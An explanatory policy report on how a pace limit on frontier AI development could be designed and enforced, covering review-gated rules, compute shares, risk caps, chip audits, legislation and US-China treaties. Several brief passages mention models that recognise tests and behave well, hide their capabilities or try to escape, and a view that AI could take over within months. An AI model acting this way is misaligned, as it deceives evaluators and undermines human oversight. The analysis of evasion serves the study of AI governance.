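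The answer also depends on which causes of the speed-up count. METR's central estimates imply a speed-up of 1.9 from all causes but only about 1.7 from AI alone. METR still found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, because its estimates are so uncertain.

Finally, Anthropic could apply the threshold to the models it has or to the models it expects to have, which is partly why it gave different answers in its system card and its filing to investors in November. If crossing the threshold also forced the company to slow down, it would have a strong reason to choose the baseline, cause and date that put it below the threshold.

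### Computing power for training and experiments

Companies already track computing power closely because it is one of their largest costs, so a cap on the computing power used in one training run would be fairly easy to check. But if training kept getting more efficient at the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, a company that never increased its computing power would still gain about seven ECI points a year, half the frontier's recent pace. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei thinks limits on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI are easier to get around than tests of how a model behaves.

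The AI Futures Project would also restrict experiments, by setting minimum shares of computing power for other uses. Its tentative proposal, developed in about a week, would require a company to use perhaps 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 left for training new models, experiments and the AI systems that do research. If the government raised the customers' share to 100%, the rule would amount to a pause.

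The AI Futures Project describes several ways a company could get around the customer minimum. The company could stockpile training data before the rule started, sell computing power to another company that generated training data and sold it back, or train on records of its customers' use. The group would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

A company could count its ordinary research toward the 25% by calling it safety research. To discourage this, the group would make the company publish nearly all the code and results from work counted toward that share. A company that did capability research there would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its rivals. But it might keep its best code out of these experiments, which would make them less useful for the models it sells. The group would therefore start at about 5%, adjust the publication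 rules, and raise the share later.

The government would adjust these percentages according to how fast measured capabilities grew, not how much review remained unfinished, so a company could stay within its 5% and still build models faster than anyone could check them. Keeping the percentages constant would also gain most of the extra time at fairly low capability levels, according to the group's own analysis, while the risks and the value of extra time are greatest later. One advantage is that the same percentages apply to every company, so a hostile government couldn't easily use them to punish one it disliked.

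In *AI 2040*, the international scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, the US and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Developers also publish all their AI research, not only their safety research. The group thinks US limits alone could gain a year or so at most, because it estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

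### Risk caps and safety cases

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term option limits risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would average their estimates and set a maximum. The group suggests, for example, about 1% per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. That is close to the 40% the group thinks the US might achieve while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. US aviation rules, by contrast, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

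A company could meet this cap by moving more slowly, monitoring its agents more closely or choosing a safer but less efficient kind of model. That flexibility is an advantage over a fixed share of chips. But the cap would be only as reliable as the assessors' estimates, and nobody has shown that assessors can tell a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one. Companies would also press them for lower figures. Criticizing Amodei's proposals for risk reports, thezvi doubts that rules for a written report could stop a company that wanted to game it. He adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its real policy.

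OpenAI has called for safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue, which would turn something like its own August hold into a general rule. A safety case doesn't rely on a number that a company could game, and a company whose case fails can fix the problem and try again. But if the company judges its own case, neither a shortage of outside reviewers nor a weak argument would delay it.

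An earlier scheme also tied progress to evidence about particular models. In their 2023 paper on coordinated pausing, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The developer tells the others, and they pause related work too.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
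5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

If every developer pauses when one finds a problem, the one that found it doesn't fall behind. Pauses could be organised in several ways, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal requirement. The weakness is that work continues until someone finds a failure. If evaluators are too busy to test a model, or the model recognises the tests and behaves well, nobody pauses. A shortage of reviewers would therefore make pauses less frequent, when it should make them more frequent.

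### A review-gated rule with dates

The opposite default would delay the next training run until reviewers had finished with the last generation. Suppose a developer finishes generation A on January 4, 2027, and outside reviewers take 11 weeks, until March 22, to answer an agreed list of questions. Because AI has doubled the speed of its research, the developer is ready to start the next run after eight weeks, on March 1, but has to wait another three. Training and testing then take 10 weeks, so generation B arrives on May 31 instead of May 10.

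The table continues the example, assuming that research speed doubles with each generation and that every review finds the model safe enough to continue.

| Generation | Research speed-up | Finished without the rule | Finished with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | January 4, 2027 | January 4, 2027 |
| B | 2 times | May 10, 2027 | May 31, 2027 |
| C | 4 times | August 16, 2027 | October 25, 2027 |
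| D | 8 times | November 8, 2027 | March 20, 2028 |

Without the rule, the interval shrinks from 18 weeks to 14 and then 12, while with it the interval stays at 21 weeks, 11 for the review and 10 for training and testing. Legislators don't have to choose the interval, because it changes with the length of the review. If more staff cut the review to six weeks, the interval would fall to 16 weeks from generation C onwards, and if a shortage stretched the review to 16 weeks, it would rise to 26. The developer would also gain by answering reviewers' questions promptly, because every week it spent commenting on a draft would delay its next model.

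The rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last. While the developer waits 11 weeks to train generation D, its researchers work at eight times the original speed and do 88 weeks' worth of research, compared with the 16 weeks' worth that a whole generation originally needed. Generation D might then be a much larger improvement and take longer than 11 weeks to review. A cap on computing power for experiments would help by limiting how much the developer could do while it waited.

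Developers could also look for gaps in the definitions. A developer that started training its next generation the day before it finished the current one would have no unreviewed generation at that moment, so the rule would have to limit how many could be in progress at once. It would also have to cover further reinforcement learning on an existing base model, or a company could avoid the limit by calling its next three generations updates. A developer that wanted a shorter wait could lobby to cut the list of questions from ten to five.

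The most important detail is what happens when reviewers are late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a proposed framework under which CAISI would evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity. In the example above, a 60-day deadline would allow every generation to be released before its 11-week review had finished. With no deadline, an understaffed agency could halt the industry by accident, and politicians would press it to approve models quickly. A fairer compromise might be a deadline that the agency could extend for a stated reason, such as a developer withholding data.

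### Which proposals depend on reviewers

| Proposal | What it would limit | Link to reviewer capacity |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Unspecified | None |
| Amodei, September | Progress past checkpoints | Evaluators must confirm the safety evidence |
| Amodei, November | Research use of a new model for 60 to 90 days | An agency may lengthen the wait |
| AI Futures Project, computing shares | Chips left for AI research | None |
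| AI Futures Project, nine-month rule | Age of the models that do AI research | None, but reviewers get nine months |
| AI Futures Project, risk cap | Estimated risk per month | Assessors must produce the estimates |
| Institute for Progress | Automated research past a risk threshold | Separate funding for CAISI |
| OpenAI | Continuing frontier reinforcement-learning runs | Depends on who judges the safety case |
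| Alaga and Schuett | Work related to a dangerous capability | Pauses happen only if evaluators find a failure |

Amodei's November proposals also include mandatory testing by the government or licensed evaluators, who could block internal training as well as releases. This would come closest to a review gate if developers couldn't proceed without approval. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that companies should set voluntary standards without waiting for Congress, and that embedded evaluators would make those standards easier to verify.

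The clearest staffing figure comes from the Institute for Progress, which proposed a staff of 184 for CAISI and later recommended funding of at least $84 million a year. If two thirds of that staff reviewed models, and reviewing each generation took the 275 person-weeks assumed earlier, they could check one generation from each of five developers about every 11 weeks. CAISI would still have to find about 120 qualified reviewers, several times as many people as METR employs.

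## How a pace limit could be enforced

Even with 120 qualified reviewers, CAISI could not enforce a pace limit if developers were free to withhold a model or ignore the reviewers' verdict. Enforcement needs a body with legal authority, a requirement that developers declare what they are building, checks on those declarations, and a penalty that outweighs the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer under the review-gated rule has finished generation A and must wait 11 weeks before it trains generation B. It has 100,000 chips and secretly starts the run on 5,000 of them. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 5,000 of them would complete about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in the 11 weeks. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. A twentieth of the company's chips is enough for a substantial run.

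### What developers would declare

Amodei's November proposals would require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that details them, notes that companies would disclose serious incidents publicly but could give sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without publishing it. Enforcing a pace limit would also require the number and location of the company's chips, the start and end dates of each large run, and a list of the models that do AI research. Companies already keep most of this information for their own planning.

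A duty to declare training runs makes breaches easier to prosecute, because a regulator only has to show that a run took place and the company hid it, not that the resulting model was dangerous.

### Computing records and chip counts

Data centres log which job ran on which chips and for how long. An auditor can add up the logged hours and compare them with what the chips could have done. In the example, 100,000 chips provide about 185 million chip-hours in 11 weeks, and the secret run uses about nine million. If the developer left the run out of the logs, it could easily explain a gap of that size as repairs and idle time. It could also log the run as work for customers, so the auditor would have to compare the logs with customers' bills.

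In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in its memory. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, and the developer would have to provide a training record that reproduces the fingerprints. If 5% of the chips had worked on a secret training run, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them 99.4% of the time. The method depends on chip software that the owner can't alter, and on inspectors knowing about every chip.

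Chip sales are a good starting point for a list of who has large amounts of computing power, because a few companies design and manufacture nearly all advanced AI chips. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier partly through smuggled chips and partly by using American computing power in foreign data centres. Sales records would miss the smuggled chips. They would include the chips in foreign data centres but not show who was using them, so cloud companies would also have to report their large customers.

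### Data-centre inspection

Inspectors can count the chips at a declared site, measure its power use and see how its machines are connected. Satellites can help find undeclared sites because the largest AI data centres need conspicuous cooling and power equipment. But 5,000 H100s and their cooling need only about 7 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre could supply.

Inspectors would find some uses of AI chips harder to identify than others. In pretraining, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, whereas a model serving customers runs on many small groups of chips that work separately. Reinforcement learning is hard to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks. Reinforcement learning also probably allows the shortest intervals between model generations, so inspectors would have the most difficulty with the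 runs that matter most to a pace limit.

### Outside staff, interviews and whistleblowers

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pacing. Evaluators with an employee's access could read plans and training logs, and they would probably hear colleagues discussing a new model. They could still miss a training run that a small team kept secret. METR's evaluators at Anthropic also can't see model architecture, so if a model performed better than its declared computing power suggested, they would struggle to tell whether it had a clever design or the declaration was false.

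Inspectors could look for inconsistencies by privately asking people on several teams which model they used last week and what it replaced. If 50 people know about a secret training run and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If only ten people know, the chance falls to 40%. Automated research weakens this check, because a run that once needed a large team may soon need only a few people directing agents.

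How likely people are to speak up depends on what happens to them afterwards. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage them. An engineer who maintains the chips and notices an unexplained computing job might not qualify. Three safety researchers lost their jobs at OpenAI after working with METR, and whatever the merits of their case, this is likely to make others more cautious.

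### Better algorithms and small runs

None of these checks works well against a developer that needs less computing power. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that matched the best American models in early 2025 with reportedly a fraction of the computing power.

If training keeps becoming three times as efficient each year, in about two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. To keep blocking the same capability, a regulator would have to lower its compute threshold by two thirds every year, and each cut would bring more companies, universities and ordinary products under the rule.

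The research behind these gains leaves little trace, since an efficient training method may begin as a few lines of code and some small experiments. Tests of the finished model catch improvements from any source, but Rodriguez points out that by then hackers could steal the model or, if it is capable enough, it might try to escape. The tests also work only if the model doesn't hide what it can do.

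### Existing powers and proposed laws

Few governments have the authority to use these checks. The table gives the main instruments as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Sale of a model in the EU |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nothing |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force | Nothing through licensing, which it rules out |
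| Senate draft, September 2026 | Not law | Models judged unsafe |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | Training, modification and release |
| Amodei's five principles | An essay | Training, internal use and release |

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, the threshold above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

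However, the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission couldn't stop the secret run in the example, and it would have little power over a company that kept generation B for its own researchers in California. An order to withdraw an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, would not affect copies already in use.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €60 billion in turnover would pay at most €1.8 billion. If breaking a pace limit were worth €5 billion to the company and it had a 50% chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed €10 billion to deter it. An order to stop using the model would work better because it removes the gain.

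### The White House Accord

The United States has relied on persuasion. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The agreement does not limit the pace of development. At its launch on September 29, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which also includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

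Dates followed on December 3, when officials met the signatories: SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the milestones:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly.
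- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

An auditor with access to training records could later check a pace limit too, so the Accord may set up part of what enforcement would require. But each company hires its own auditor, and the government has announced no penalty for missing a date. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but a company that promised only to "aim" at a target can miss it without necessarily breaking the promise.

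### Bills in Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go furthest. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), it covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such systems until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The act would permanently ban AI that surpasses people across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

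After the pause, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute covered models. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the department could inspect models before release and order a company to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

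The staffing condition resembles a review gate, since development would resume only once reviewers were in place. But the department would have to hire enough experts from a very small pool. An administration that wanted a permanent pause could leave posts empty, and one that opposed the pause could declare the department fully staffed when it had too few reviewers.

A pause also lets companies store up computing power and ideas. Suppose that during a one-year pause a company doubles its chips and uses small experiments to triple the efficiency of training. Its first training run afterwards could use the equivalent of six times the computing power. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling, that would add about 12 points, or ten months of recent progress, in one step just as reviewers returned to work. A ceiling that rises slowly after the pause would spread the gain over several generations. A limit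 on new data centres would reduce the stockpile. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centres earlier in the year.

Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. The Democrats won both chambers in November (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*), but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to enact it.

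A narrower law is more likely to pass. Senate negotiators' September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). California, New York and Illinois have acted faster than the federal government, so a weak federal law that overrides theirs could leave reviewers with less than they have now. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

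### Who would control the regulator

A government that can stop a training run has power over some of the world's most valuable companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He thinks Amodei doesn't consider how to control the officials who would hold a kill switch, and that the largest companies could shut out newcomers through rules only they can afford to follow.

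Le Pogam's first charge is too strong. In June, Amodei proposed restricting the power to block models to four named risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the November version requires a defined administrative process. Such protections can slow an agency down, and a company could avoid a 90-day wait by using its model during a six-month appeal, unless the order stays in force until the appeal ends. The second charge is harder to answer. A computing-power threshold spares small companies, but a company that grows past it would face the same paperwork as Anthropic with much less revenue to pay for it.

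Hot Air claims that Anthropic and its associates would control the evaluators. METR has social ties to Anthropic, but it has also published findings that Anthropic understated its own acceleration. A public agency that chose and paid the evaluators would reduce the problem.

Without a limit, power can also become concentrated. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, note that companies already seem to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. If progress accelerates, the same delay would create a much larger gap in capability between internal and public models, which could give one company a large advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. Limiting internal use would narrow this gap, but limiting only releases would widen it.

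### Agreements among companies

Companies could agree on a limit without waiting for Congress, but competition law is an obstacle. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, with fines of up to $100 million for companies and prison terms of up to ten years for individuals. The EU's equivalent lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. An agreement among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to train no new model before June would closely resemble what both laws prohibit.

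Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had barred its engineers from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could argue that their case differs because the danger comes from the product and also threatens people who never buy it, but few executives would want to test that in court.

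Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could grant an exemption or, more simply, impose the limit itself, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. A company may also slow down on its own and publish its reasons, as Anthropic did in November. Sharing safety techniques carries less legal risk than agreeing on dates.

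Legal permission might not be enough to bring about a slowdown. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the companies' competing incentives could make one unlikely even though their leaders called for it.

### The United States and China

A law in one country also leaves foreign developers free to continue. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American progress slowed to half its speed and Chinese progress didn't change, a lead of that size would last one to two years. If Chinese companies progress partly by copying American ones, they would slow down as well and the lead would last longer.

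The effect on the American lead depends on the size of the limit. The six 90-day waits in the earlier example would delay American companies by about four months, less than the low end of Amodei's estimate of the lead. The nine-month rule or a long pause could eliminate it entirely.

Open-weight models shorten the time a pace limit could provide, because the best of them are only about four months behind the frontier. If the leading companies slowed to half speed and open-weight developers kept their pace, the open-weight models would catch up in eight months. Anyone could then modify a frontier model without an evaluator present. A computing threshold would apply to open-weight developers in the country that adopts it, but several of the strongest developers are Chinese.

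Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their advantage in computing power. According to The Decoder, it cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total AI computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If those figures are right, export controls could make up for some of the time lost to a slowdown. They would also make China less willing to accept a limit that preserves an American lead.

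In September, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

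None of this limits training or lets either country inspect the other. Shared testing methods would still be useful, because a limit based on capability would need tests that both governments accept. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes unresolved disputes over chip export controls. A treaty would need both countries to say exactly how many chips they have.

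### Draft treaties

The most detailed draft comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

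| What the treaty measures | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of connected chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Owners register them and move them to monitored sites |
| Training run | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers declare it, and inspectors monitor it |
| Training run | More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ operations | Banned |

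The largest training run the treaty permits would use about a twentieth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, so the treaty would halt frontier training rather than limit its pace. The chip threshold follows from the training limit, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations at the rate assumed earlier. A hundred such groups could do it in 18 days if they worked together efficiently, which is difficult over ordinary internet connections but may become easier.

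The draft adds monitoring of chip production, inspections of suspected sites and protection for whistleblowers. It also bans some research, because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous. This ban would be the hardest part to verify, since inspectors would have to learn what a few researchers were thinking about. The response to a breach could escalate from trade restrictions to sabotage or military strikes on data centres. A country would have to be very sure of its evidence before it used force, and it is unlikely to be that sure about a secret run on a few thousand chips.

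A pacing treaty could use the same mechanisms with a higher limit that rose over time. Both governments would have to agree on how fast it rose, and either could accuse the other of choosing a rate that suited its own companies.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to leaving enforcement to one group of countries. It proposes a United Nations process on verification before the next major advance in capability, and a body with wider legitimacy that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. Countries without frontier companies would gain a say, but the UN would still need the United States and China to open their data centres.

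### Trump, Huang, Amodei and Christiano

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed and would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain superintelligence, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He acknowledged that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful handling. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Xi's position commits China to little unless China accepts inspections, which the United States would not negotiate under Trump's position.

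Jensen Huang was for years the industry's most prominent critic of Amodei's warnings. He resigned in November as chief executive of Nvidia, which earns more when companies train more. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said and argued that AI becomes safer when companies develop it in the open. Open development lets many more people look for flaws, which would ease the shortage of reviewers for released models but not for models that companies use internally.

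Amodei wants companies to go slower but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Fist and Khan also say that delay would hold back new cures. Rodriguez replies that people could keep using existing models during a slowdown, and that scientists have barely begun to exploit them. This would make up for part of the loss, but not for the cures that only a more capable model could help find.

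Casar considers Amodei's plan too weak and argues in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that Congress has to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the organisation that METR grew out of, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Zvi reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

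Amodei and Christiano both want more time for safety work and disagree mostly about how much time is left. If Christiano's shortest estimate is right, a bill the new Congress took up in January 2027 would have to pass, create or expand an agency, and take effect by May.
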